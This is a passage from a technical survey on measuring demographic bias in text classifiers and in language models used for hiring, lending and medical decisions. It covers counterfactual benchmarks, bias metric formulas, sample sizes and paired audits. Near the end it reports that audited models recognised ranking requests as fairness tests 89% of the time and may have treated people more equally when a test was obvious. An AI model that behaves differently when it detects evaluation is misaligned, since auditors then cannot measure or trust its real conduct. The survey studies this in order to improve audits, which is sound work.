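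### Checking the estimates against edited texts

These methods can disagree, and until 2022 there was no large set of natural texts for testing which was right. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built one, *CEBaB*, from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers rewrote each review so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became good, bad or unmentioned while the rest stayed the same. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" became "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Other workers checked the results. The full set has 15,089 texts.

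For an original $x$ and its rewrite $x'$, the measured effect is $f(x') - f(x)$, where $f$ here is the vector of scores for one to five stars. The error of an explanation method is the distance between the measured effect and the method's estimate of it. The four aspects are not protected attributes, but they pose the same problem as dialect, since many different words can express bad service.

Rewriting reviews to change the food from bad to good raised BERT's predicted ratings by an average of 1.90 stars and people's ratings by 1.84. The same change to service raised BERT's predictions by 1.42 stars and people's ratings by 0.98, so BERT relied on service more than people did.

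A simple baseline gave the best estimates. To estimate how bad food affects the classifier's score for a review, it looks for another real review with bad food and the same labels for the other aspects, then compares the two scores. It estimated both the direction and the size of effects better than concept activation vectors and CausaLM did. INLP tied with it on direction only. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the baseline used predicted labels for every aspect and was given the change to estimate, while the other three methods had neither. But the result is encouraging for anyone with a large collection of texts, since matching needs no access to the classifier's weights.

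Two later approaches imitate the rewrites. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) trains a second model to reproduce the classifier's behaviour on both original and counterfactual texts. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) uses a language model to write the counterfactual texts, an approach that outperformed matching on the restaurant reviews.

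### When changing one concept changes others

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) obtained the opposite ranking with longer texts and a different ground truth. They invented causal models for three tasks: screening job applicants' personal statements, predicting violence against nurses and detecting diseases. In the first model, an applicant's gender affects their education and work experience, which affect their quality as a candidate. GPT-4o then used each set of variable values, a template and some personal details to write a text of about 300 words.

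Toker and colleagues changed an applicant's gender by keeping the template, personal details and random factors fixed, recomputing every variable that depends on gender, and having GPT-4o write the statement again. These are the three steps of Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual, and Toker and colleagues could carry them out because they had written the causal model themselves.

The explanation methods were tested on five models. A perfect method has an error distance of 0. Order-faithfulness measures how often a method correctly ranks the effects of two changes. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

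| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Counterfactuals by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease detection only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The third row is essentially the baseline that performed best on the restaurant reviews. The best method here matches similar texts using the representation of a network trained to predict the same label. Its error was 0.16 when explaining DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, but 0.48 for GPT-4o. The difference is probably because the matching network resembled DeBERTa, so the method's advantage may be smaller for a commercial service whose design is secret.

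Counterfactuals written by a language model score poorly partly because of what the new benchmark measures. The language model edits an existing text, as the crowdworkers did, while the benchmark regenerates the text after education and experience have changed. An edit that replaced only the gendered words would test functional dependence well but still get a large error here. Matching avoids some of this problem because it uses texts that the same process produced. In real data, matched texts carry the dataset's correlations, including those introduced by data collection.

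Toker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o reacted less to demographic changes than the models they had trained, and suggest that its developers had trained this sensitivity away. That fits the job application results, where changing race moved GPT-4o's output by 0.417, compared with 0.522 to 0.742 for the trained models. But in the nurse results, changing race moved GPT-4o's output by 0.724, the most of any model and more than the 0.484 that the causal model implies. GPT-4o also wasn't trained on these datasets, which may explain some of its lower sensitivity.

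For the job applications, race was the third most influential concept for GPT-4o, after work experience and education. Both the best matching method and the language model's counterfactuals put work experience and education in their top three, but one had age in place of race and the other had socioeconomic status.

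## From single texts to a bias metric

Most of the measures in earlier sections describe how a classifier treats one text. To compare two classifiers, or to check one before release, a developer has to combine thousands of these measurements into one figure, usually called a bias metric or fairness metric. How the developer combines them can affect whether a classifier looks biased.

Czarnowska and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in NLP and collected the metrics that measure a difference between groups on a practical task. They left out metrics that depend on predicting the protected attribute. Of the 26 metrics they found, 22 are versions of three formulas.

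### Three formulas

Each formula has two parts that the researcher chooses. A scoring function $\psi$ turns a set of texts into a measurement, such as a false positive rate or an average score. A comparison function $d$ turns two or more measurements into one number, such as their absolute difference. Let $G$ be the set of groups and $S_g$ the test texts about group $g$.

The *pairwise comparison metric* compares every pair of groups:

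$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\{g,g'\}\subset G} d\big(\psi(S_g),\,\psi(S_{g'})\big)$$

If $N$ is the number of pairs, the result is the typical difference between two groups.

The *background comparison metric* compares each group with a background $B_g$, which could be all the test texts or the texts about a privileged group:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g\in G} d\big(\psi(B_g),\,\psi(S_g)\big)$$

Leaving out the sum gives a separate result for each group.

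The *multi-group comparison metric* compares all the groups at once, for example by taking the standard deviation of their measurements:

$$d\big(\psi(S_{g_1}),\,\psi(S_{g_2}),\dots\big)$$

It can show that an attribute matters but not which group is affected.

All three also have a counterfactual version, in which $S_g$ contains only the versions of a single text that mention group $g$, and the researcher averages the results over texts. The table shows where some familiar metrics fit.

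| Metric | Formula | Scoring function | Comparison function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues' sum of false positive differences | Group, background | False positive rate | Absolute difference from the rate on all texts |
| True negative rate disparity | Group, pairwise | True negative rate | Absolute difference |
| Counterfactual gap | Counterfactual, background | Score | Absolute difference from the original text |
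| ScoreSens | Counterfactual, background, one result per name | Score | Signed difference from the original text |
| ScoreDev | Counterfactual, multi-group | Score | Standard deviation |
| ScoreRange | Counterfactual, multi-group | Score | Highest minus lowest |

Four metrics don't fit, including LabelDist. Two of the others compare harmless texts about a group with toxic texts about everyone else, or the reverse, so they need different scoring functions for the group and the background. The individual unfairness score of Wang and colleagues, which came later, does fit, as a background comparison between a text and the average of its other versions.

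Of the 22 metrics, 16 are group metrics and six are counterfactual metrics. Thirteen of the group metrics use the classifier's decisions, while all six counterfactual metrics use its scores. So when a group metric and a counterfactual metric disagree, the reason may be the threshold that turns scores into decisions, rather than the difference between comparing groups and comparing versions of a text.

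### Averaging before or after comparing

Suppose a classifier gives these scores to two texts, each written in three versions:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Text 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A group metric averages each group's scores across texts and then compares the averages, which are equal here, so the disparity is 0. A counterfactual metric compares the groups' scores within each text before averaging across texts. In each text, the three pairs of groups differ by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so the mean pairwise gap is 0.267 and the mean range is 0.4. No group scores higher on average, but changing the group in a given text changes its score considerably.

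A threshold changes the result again. The next table shows the share of each group's texts that score above it.

| Threshold | Group A | Group B | Group C | Mean pairwise difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.333 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A site with a threshold of 0.3 removes every text about group B, and a site with a threshold of 0.5 removes none. The metric is 0.333 in both cases. A metric computed from decisions is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the results for each group. If the developer doesn't know what threshold a site will use, the metric should cover a range of thresholds.

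### Which choices changed the verdict

Czarnowska and colleagues tested the metrics on three models built on RoBERTa. Two were sentiment classifiers, one with positive and negative labels and one with a neutral label as well. The third was a named entity recogniser, which marks the names of people, places and organisations. For the sentiment classifiers, they wrote 60 sentence templates for each of seven protected attributes, split equally between positive, neutral and negative. They tested the entity recogniser only on nationality, using 22 templates with a slot for a country, which they filled from six groups of countries sorted by GDP.

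Disability affected the sentiment classifiers most and nationality least. The entity recogniser performed very differently on the richest countries than on countries with lower GDP. A signed metric showed that the model gave the names of the richest countries a lower probability of being locations.

The choice of scoring function mattered most. For the two-label classifier, a metric using false negative rates showed a prominent bias concerning "cis" people, but the same metric using false positive rates showed none. The classifier treated this group differently only in positive sentences, so a developer who checked only false positives would have missed this bias.

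Normalisation can make an attribute look worse just because it has more groups. Dixon and colleagues' measure adds up the differences without dividing by the number of groups. The disparity score adds up the differences over all pairs but divides by the number of groups, $K$. There are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so the result is $(K-1)/2$ times the average difference, which is 6 times the average for the 13 disability groups in this study and 2.5 times for the six racial groups. Disability would therefore look 2.4 times as bad as race even if the average differences were equal. Correcting the normalisation made the measured bias much lower.

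Ratios exaggerate differences between small numbers. Error rates of 0.1% and 0.3% have a ratio of 3, as do rates of 30% and 90%. In the experiments, a ratio of false negative rates made the two-label classifier's treatment of male and female names look much more unequal than the absolute difference did. Averaging over groups understates differences, because one badly treated group among many barely changes the average.

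Significance tests are used to judge whether differences could be due to chance. For nationality, the metrics showed only small differences, but these were unlikely to be due to chance. The p-value was 0.016 for the two-label classifier and about $10^{-14}$ for the three-label one.

Czarnowska and colleagues recommend starting from the question and choosing a scoring function that matches the harm, rather than computing every metric. For example, labelling positive sentences about a group as negative may do more harm than the reverse, which is a reason to use false negative rates. They also suggest using at least one metric based on decisions and one based on scores. All the chosen metrics should be reported, whether or not they show bias, so that a developer can't search through 22 metrics for a favourable one.

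### A remedy that helps one metric and harms another

Whether a remedy seems to work can also depend on the choice of metric. The table returns to the earlier comparison of Wang and colleagues' BERT classifier before and after augmentation, adding gender, religion and two more group disparities. The figures are in percentage points and were measured on Civil Comments.

| Attribute | Individual unfairness | False positive rate disparity | False negative rate disparity | Accuracy disparity |
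|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 3.17 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 5.88 | 10.04 → 18.45 | 2.05 → 2.35 |
| Gender | 0.66 → 0.50 | 0.03 → 2.00 | 11.98 → 7.57 | 3.30 → 3.60 |
| Religion | 1.27 → 0.90 | 5.77 → 5.67 | 30.90 → 24.12 | 18.07 → 14.13 |

For race, individual unfairness fell but all three group disparities grew. For religion, all four measures improved, so individual and group fairness do not always conflict. The disparities for religion are not directly comparable with the others, because Wang and colleagues add up each group's distance from the average without dividing by the number of groups. With two groups, the sum equals the difference between them, but with three it can be up to a third larger than the difference between the highest and lowest group.

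The result for race is unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets, using either the comments about race alone or the comments about all three attributes. In all eight combinations of model, dataset and training comments, augmentation lowered individual unfairness for race but raised the disparity in false positive rates. It also raised the disparity in false negative rates in seven of them. The combinations share test comments, so their results are not independent.

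Wang and colleagues don't establish why this happens, but the cause may be a cancellation like the one in the red car example. If harmless comments about one group contain more words that raise the toxicity score, a classifier may partly offset this by giving that group's identity terms a lower weight. Training on swapped terms evens out the weights, which makes the classifier more consistent when one identity term replaces another but removes the offset.

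How well other remedies worked depended on the dataset. Causal debiasing, a training method, reduced individual unfairness for gender in all four models on Civil Comments but in none on Jigsaw. For religion, it reduced unfairness in one model on Civil Comments and in all four on Jigsaw. Many of these changes were only about a tenth of a percentage point, so some may be noise.

### When metrics agree

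Metrics calculated from the same quantities tend to agree. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) applied bias mitigation methods to tabular data and found that the resulting changes in three group metrics were positively correlated. This is partly because one of the metrics is the difference in true positive rates, and another averages that difference with the difference in false positive rates. The correlation doesn't show that a group metric would agree with a counterfactual one.

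Even closely related bias metrics can give different results. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) compared eight ways of measuring bias in language models from their judgements of whether one sentence implies another. One metric accounted for more than half of the variation in the other in only five of the 28 pairs. Two metrics with very different definitions were among those that agreed fairly well. These metrics measure stereotyping in language models rather than a classifier's dependence on an attribute, but the comparison shows that results can depend heavily on how probabilities are converted into a bias score.

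### Control edits

A gap between groups is easier to interpret when compared with how much the score ordinarily moves. One way to measure this is with a control edit, which swaps one term for another from the *same* group, such as one typically female name for another.

Suppose a classifier scores a sentence 0.50 and 0.58 with two female names, and 0.52 and 0.56 with two male names. Both genders have a mean score of 0.54, but the average absolute difference between a female and a male name is 0.04. That difference looks like a small gender bias, but it is positive only because absolute differences can't cancel. Two names of the same gender differ by more, 0.06 on average.

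Many studies already have the data for this comparison. Czarnowska and colleagues, for instance, used several terms for most groups. Averaging the terms' scores before comparing groups hides how much the scores vary between terms. That variation can be large, as it was between "gay" and "LGBTQ+" in Hartmann and colleagues' moderation audit.

Control edits measure more than noise, because two female names can also suggest different ages or social classes, and a classifier's reaction to those differences may be unfair too. The within-group figure is best used as a point of comparison for the between-group figure.

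*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison for perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Average perplexity differed by about 24,000 between sentences containing "bride" and those containing "jew", compared with a range of about 1,200 for neutral words. Any fairness test that filters texts by perplexity will carry this difference into its results, according to the survey. That is a concern for methods like Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' rule, which uses GPT-2's probabilities to choose valid substitutions.

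A metric should also give similar results on repeated measurements. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the social science term for this, test–retest reliability, and gives the example of a New York teacher with 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. The equivalent check for a bias metric is to repeat the measurement with a new sample of texts, reworded templates or a retrained classifier. Some metrics would probably fail this check. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, group disparities on validation texts predicted how models ranked on test texts no better than chance.

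Instability can also hide bias. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tested language models as judges in legal cases, found that the more inconsistent models had fewer statistically significant biases. One explanation is that erratic output makes a real difference harder to detect. If so, counting significant results would make unreliable models look less biased, much as the erratic sentiment systems passed Kiritchenko and Mohammad's test.

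### How many texts are enough

A confidence interval shows how far a measured disparity could be from the true one because the sample is limited. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, derives one for group disparities. Each text has a cost, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, and the disparity $\delta$ is the difference in average cost between two groups. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average, then gives the number of texts needed to conclude with confidence $\rho$ that the disparity is not zero:

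$$n > \frac{\left(2\sigma^2 + \frac{2C}{3\gamma}\,\delta\right)\ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}{\delta^2}$$

Here $C$ is the largest possible cost, $\gamma$ is the smaller group's share of the texts, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single text's contribution to the estimate.

Ethayarajh applies the formula to a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. Establishing this bias with 95% confidence would take 11,903 sentences, assuming groups of equal size. WinoBias, then the largest dataset for this purpose, has 3,160 sentences, which is enough to establish a disparity only if it is at least 9.75 points. Ethayarajh concludes that the datasets of the time could establish only the most egregious biases.

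This is too pessimistic, because the calculation assumes the largest possible variance, $\sigma^2 = 4$. When the cost function counts errors, the variance is that large only if the system gets every sentence wrong. For a system that gets 10% wrong, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.4, and about 1,300 sentences are enough. WinoBias would be large enough for any system with an error rate of up to about 25%. In Ethayarajh's trial on another dataset, the 95% intervals contained the true value every time, which also suggests they are wider than necessary.

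Small disparities still require a lot of data to establish. By the same formula, a 1-point disparity at a 10% error rate takes about 30,000 texts. Wang and colleagues had 4,000 test comments for race, so BERT's initial disparity of 0.50 points in false positive rates can't be distinguished from zero. A measured disparity of zero wouldn't prove that the classifier treats the groups equally, either.

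The formula assumes that the texts are independent, but sentences built from the same template are not. If a classifier gives unusual outputs for one template, it may do so for hundreds of sentences made from it. Czarnowska and colleagues' 60 templates can produce thousands of sentences, but the effective sample size is closer to 60 when predicting how the classifier will treat new sentences. Resampling whole templates instead of single sentences gives an interval that better reflects this uncertainty. The same applies to counterfactual texts made from one comment.

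### Texts like those met in use

A confidence interval, however narrow, applies only to texts like those in the test set. Suppose a classifier's counterfactual gap is 0.30 on harmless comments and 0.02 on abusive ones. The average gap is 0.16 on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 0.286 on a site where 95% of comments are harmless. The developer can correct for this by weighting each kind of text by how often it occurs on the site, as long as the test set includes every important kind.

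Some datasets are unrepresentative by design. RedditBias, a collection of posts for studying bias, focuses on frequent targets of online harassment, such as women, LGBTQ+ people, Black people and non-Christians. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* recommends treating it as a stress test rather than a sample of the population, and combining it with datasets that have a different mix of groups. A stress test helps find failures, but it can't show how often users will encounter them.

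### What harm the number measures

A precise and repeatable metric can still measure the wrong thing. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) examines the 146 papers from which Czarnowska and colleagues later took their metrics. It distinguishes allocational harms, where a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, from representational harms, where a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or ignores its existence. Thirty papers gave allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing them. Another 23 had vague motivations or none.

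Papers also used the same term for different problems. "Racial bias" could mean that a sentiment classifier scored sentences differently when they contained African American names, or that a toxicity classifier gave higher scores to tweets in African American English. The first problem concerns the people a text mentions, and the second concerns the people who wrote it. Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers state which system behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why. They also recommend drawing on work about language and social hierarchies, and learning from the people the systems affect.

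Their advice affects which measure to use for a toxicity classifier. If the harm is that a site removes harmless comments about Muslims, the relevant measure is the false positive rate at the site's threshold. If the harm is that Muslims encounter abuse that the site failed to remove, the relevant measure is the false negative rate. The counterfactual gap measures neither directly. Czarnowska and colleagues accept this criticism, and partly in response they advise matching the scoring function to the harm. Wang and colleagues also adopt Blodgett and colleagues' definition of social bias, but their metrics measure only the classifier's output, not what happens to users.

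In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) also found problems in individual test items when they examined four datasets of paired sentences for measuring stereotypes in language models and in systems that resolve pronouns. The title refers to an item, labelled as a test of racial stereotypes, that follows a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon with one about an exchange student. Four of the researchers checked samples for flaws, including spelling mistakes, pairings of unrelated groups and statements wrongly treated as stereotypes.

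| Dataset | Free of the listed flaws | Free of all but basic flaws |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, between sentences | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, grammar is enough | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, world knowledge needed | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Some pairs in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs have basic flaws, such as typos, missing words or changing several things at once. Correcting these would help little, because at least 90% of the pairs would still have a more serious problem.

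These percentages are estimates from about 100 items per dataset, and they depend on how strict the list of flaws is. Flaws that affect all groups alike mostly add noise to an average rather than bias it, so a large difference between two models may still be informative. Swap tests on classifiers are easier to get right than these datasets because they only measure whether a score changes, not whether a sentence expresses a stereotype. But they can still have many of the same flaws, such as changing more than the group.

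Jacobs and Wallach explain more generally how such mismatches arise. Fairness, like socioeconomic status, can't be observed directly, so researchers infer it from things they can observe, and each inference relies on assumptions. Their clearest example is software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less at the same level of need, and only 18% of the patients the software selected were Black.

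One way to check a measure is to see whether it correlates with established measures of the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach warn that this can give false reassurance if the measures share a flaw. Two scores that both use arrests as a stand-in for crime will correlate even if the police arrest one group more readily. Similarly, two bias metrics that use the same word list will both miss proxies that the list omits, such as "mosque".

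Metrics can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the dispute between individual and group fairness is about values, specifically how much the experience of individuals should count compared with equality between groups. On this view, more data or a better formula would not settle whether augmentation made BERT fairer on race. A site that promises to treat a comment the same whichever race it mentions has a reason to prefer the augmented model, while a site that wants equal error rates for comments about Black and white people has a reason to prefer the original.

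## Language models used as classifiers

A general language model becomes a text classifier when someone gives it a document and asks for a label, for example "Should this applicant get an interview? Answer yes or no." It doesn't need to be trained on labelled examples first. Its labels can still depend on protected attributes, but this is harder to measure because the model writes text instead of returning a score, and its answer depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the document. Most commercial models also run on their developers' servers, so outsiders can swap identity terms in the document but can't compute derivatives, which require the model's weights.

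Most of the evidence comes from paired audits, in which researchers submit the same document under different names or stated attributes. Two large audits from late 2026 found little or no difference between groups. One of them, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on job applications, credit files and emergency cases. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. Earlier audits found disparities in both directions, sometimes in the same model.

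### Getting a score from a model that writes text

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write next. When the prompt asks for yes or no, an auditor can use the probabilities of those two tokens:

$$f = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}, \qquad z = \log\frac{f}{1-f} = \log\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})}$$

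The score $f$ and the log-odds $z$ then play the same roles as in the toy classifier. This works only if the model nearly always answers yes or no, so the auditor should check that the two probabilities add up to almost 1.

If a service doesn't return token probabilities, the auditor can send the same prompt many times and count how often the answer is yes. When the true rate is near 50%, each version of a text needs about 4,800 runs before a difference of 2 percentage points exceeds the 95% margin of error. Most audits instead run each version a few times and average over many documents.

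Temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens. At temperature 0, it picks the most probable token each time, so repeated runs mostly agree, but a 51% chance of "yes" gives the same output as a 99% chance. Ratings on a scale can also hide small differences. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked models to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10. Llama 3.2 3B gave each of six cases one fixed rating, regardless of the patient's race or sex. Either race and sex had no effect, or their effect was too small to change the rating by a whole point.

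At higher temperatures, a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Young and Matthews call the rate of this variation the noise floor. With Ministral 3 14B, two runs of the same prompt with different seeds (the numbers that fix the model's random choices) gave different pain ratings 35% of the time. When they changed the patient's identity but kept the same seed, the rating changed only about 5% of the time. The two rates aren't comparable, because sharing a seed removes much of the noise. A fair comparison would use different seeds for both.

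### A paired audit from start to finish

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues audited Claude 2.0 in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). The model is long outdated, but their method is still a good template.

The researchers used a language model to generate 96 kinds of decision and write a short template for each, with slots for age, race and gender. They kept the 70 in which "yes" was clearly good for the person. The decisions included whether to grant parole and whether to approve an organ transplant. One template is about whether a firm should offer a job to an accountant with excellent grades but little experience.

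The researchers filled the slots in each template with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 135 versions of each template and 9,450 prompts. A second set of prompts stated the age but used names to suggest race and gender. For each prompt, they recorded the log-odds of "yes".

The last step is a regression that separates the effect of the attribute from the effect of the document. In simplified form,

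$$z_{da} = \mu + \alpha_d + \beta_a + u_{da} + \varepsilon_{da}$$

where $\alpha_d$ is how favourable document $d$ is in general, $\beta_a$ is the average effect of attribute $a$, and $u_{da}$ allows the attribute to matter more in some documents than in others. Tamkin and colleagues call $\beta_a$ the discrimination score. It measures the effect relative to a white 60-year-old man, so a positive score means that the model favours the group.

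Here is an invented example with two documents.

| Document | "Yes", white man | "Yes", Black man | Log-odds, white man | Log-odds, Black man | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job offer | 50% | 57% | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Mortgage | 90% | 93% | 2.20 | 2.59 | 0.39 |

The mortgage application is much stronger, and $\alpha_d$ captures that. The discrimination score is the average of the last column, about 0.34, and $u_{da}$ accounts for most of what is left. The difference in percentage points is smaller for the mortgage, but only because a probability of 90% cannot rise much further.

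When every group appears with every document, as it did here, subtracting average log-odds gives nearly the same answer as the regression. A difference in averages is more likely to be misleading when the sample is unbalanced. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for a subset of job applications, and the rating difference between Black and white applicants seemed to shift by 0.32 points. But the Black names in that subset happened to be on weaker applications. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the shift was only 0.01.

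An auditor can give the prompt its own term in the regression or repeat the whole analysis with different prompts. Tamkin and colleagues repeated the analysis with the questions rewritten in six styles. The direction of the results stayed the same, but the differences were larger when the prompt used emotional phrases like "I really just want to make the right call here" and smaller when it listed the facts formally.

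Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were larger when the prompt stated them than when it gave only a name. With names alone, the effect for Black people was not statistically significant.

Tamkin and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the prompt. Two of the most effective were telling the model that discrimination is illegal and asking it to decide as if it had seen the profile without protected characteristics. With these instructions, the average discrimination score fell to about 0.15, and a score of that size would move a 50% chance of "yes" to 54%. The new decisions still correlated with the old ones at about 0.92, so the instructions changed little else.

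### Audits from 2026

Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 applications in each of their three areas and tested each application under 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two genders. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applications in groups of four. Black applicants' job ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants' (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), but the difference was not significant after correction. Their interview rate differed from white applicants' by 0.2 percentage points, on a base of 56%.

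When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that differed only in the applicant's name, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show that the models were avoiding racial comparisons in particular. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by using groups of applications of varying quality, arranged so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and position in the list.

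In these disguised rankings, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions. In standardised terms, this effect was about twice as large as the largest demographic effect, but the two estimates are too uncertain to establish that position mattered more. In an audit that always listed white applicants first, the effect of position could easily have been mistaken for an effect of race.

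To find out what their method could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the emergency rankings. When they added a difference of 0.50 positions, they measured 0.48. When they added 0.10, they measured 0.08, but the interval included zero. The audit would therefore have caught large disparities in these rankings but could have missed small ones.

Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two. The models ranged from older ones such as GPT-4.1 mini to Beam, an open-weight model released in October 2026. None of 1,386 comparisons between patients of different race or sex was significant after correction across the whole study. Six were significant under a less strict correction within each model, and in all six the model gave Black patients a higher pain rating or more opioids than white men. On the 50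 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points out of 10.

The results for opioids were less precise. The margin would have to be about 16 percentage points to rule out every difference between groups in how often models offered them, and a gap that large would be a serious disparity in a hospital. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on the clinician's cases also offered opioids to white men at least 95% of the time, so no other group could be offered them much more often.

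In an early version of the audit, each case included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models tested repeated that number in every answer. The researchers removed the rating, because a test document can reveal a disparity only if the model has to make its own judgment.

A hospital's choice of model would have affected the recommended opioid dose far more than differences between patients. For the white male patient, the share of answers recommending the higher dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

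### Why earlier audits disagreed

One possible explanation is that newer models have different biases. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history but different names, and the model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The table shows gaps in the interview rate, in percentage points. A positive number means that white or male candidates had the higher rate.

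| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The gaps for GPT-5.4-mini, the newest OpenAI model listed here, were indistinguishable from zero. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the 14 models that significantly favoured white or male candidates. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between model generations, and suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal.

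That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5-turbo was their only model from 2023. Claude 2.0 came out the same year and favoured people who weren't white, and GPT-3.5 itself showed the opposite preference in an earlier audit. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. For each of 801 applicants, they made eight versions of the résumé and interview transcript, one for each combination of four races and two genders. Eight models summarised each candidate and then rated them from 1 to 5. Women got moderately higher ratings than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally got moderately higher ratings than white ones.

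The pattern in GPT-3.5 persisted when Gaebler and colleagues reworded the prompt, removed the interviews or told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines. To test whether the model was responding to the district's diverse population, they also replaced the district's name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia, and the results were similar.

Gao and colleagues' audit differed from this one in the job, the documents and the form of the answer, and any of these differences could explain the reversal. Other audits have also produced conflicting results. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found significant preferences for profiles associated with white people over those associated with Black people.

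Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, suspected that measured bias depends on the form of the question. He gave 14 models requests for financial help and varied only how the models had to judge them. The models favoured ethnic minorities when rating one request at a time but penalised some minorities when ranking requests side by side. When models divided $10,000 among several people, racial disparities averaged $36 if the requests differed only in name and $121 if they also described different situations. The models may have treated people more equally when only the names differed because that made the test obvious.

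Vohra and Ravikiran tried to reproduce the reversal in hiring, lending and emergency care but couldn't. They did find the rating advantage in hiring, at about half the size. They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one Lukk reported in hiring, but not in lending or emergency care. They also allowed ties, which may have removed part of the effect. So the form of the question can change the direction of measured bias, but doesn't always do so.

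Results also depend on which cues signal group membership. Names carry other information, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues for the same group produce different average outcomes. Tan and colleagues wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, hobbies, volunteering and activities typical of four ethnicities and two genders. Eighteen models favoured the résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men, whereas most name-based audits of recent models have found an advantage for women or no gender gap. The results may differ because the jobs were in Singapore rather than the United States, or because the models reacted to the hobbies themselves.

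### Realistic prompts and anti-bias instructions

Instructions not to discriminate worked well in Tamkin and colleagues' short scenarios. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still worked in prompts more like those an employer might write. They used real résumés with different names and included one of four anti-bias instructions in every prompt.

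Karvonen and Marks had language models decide which job candidates to interview. The models showed almost no bias when given a simple prompt. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the company was Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. The gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. The biases always favoured Black and female candidates.

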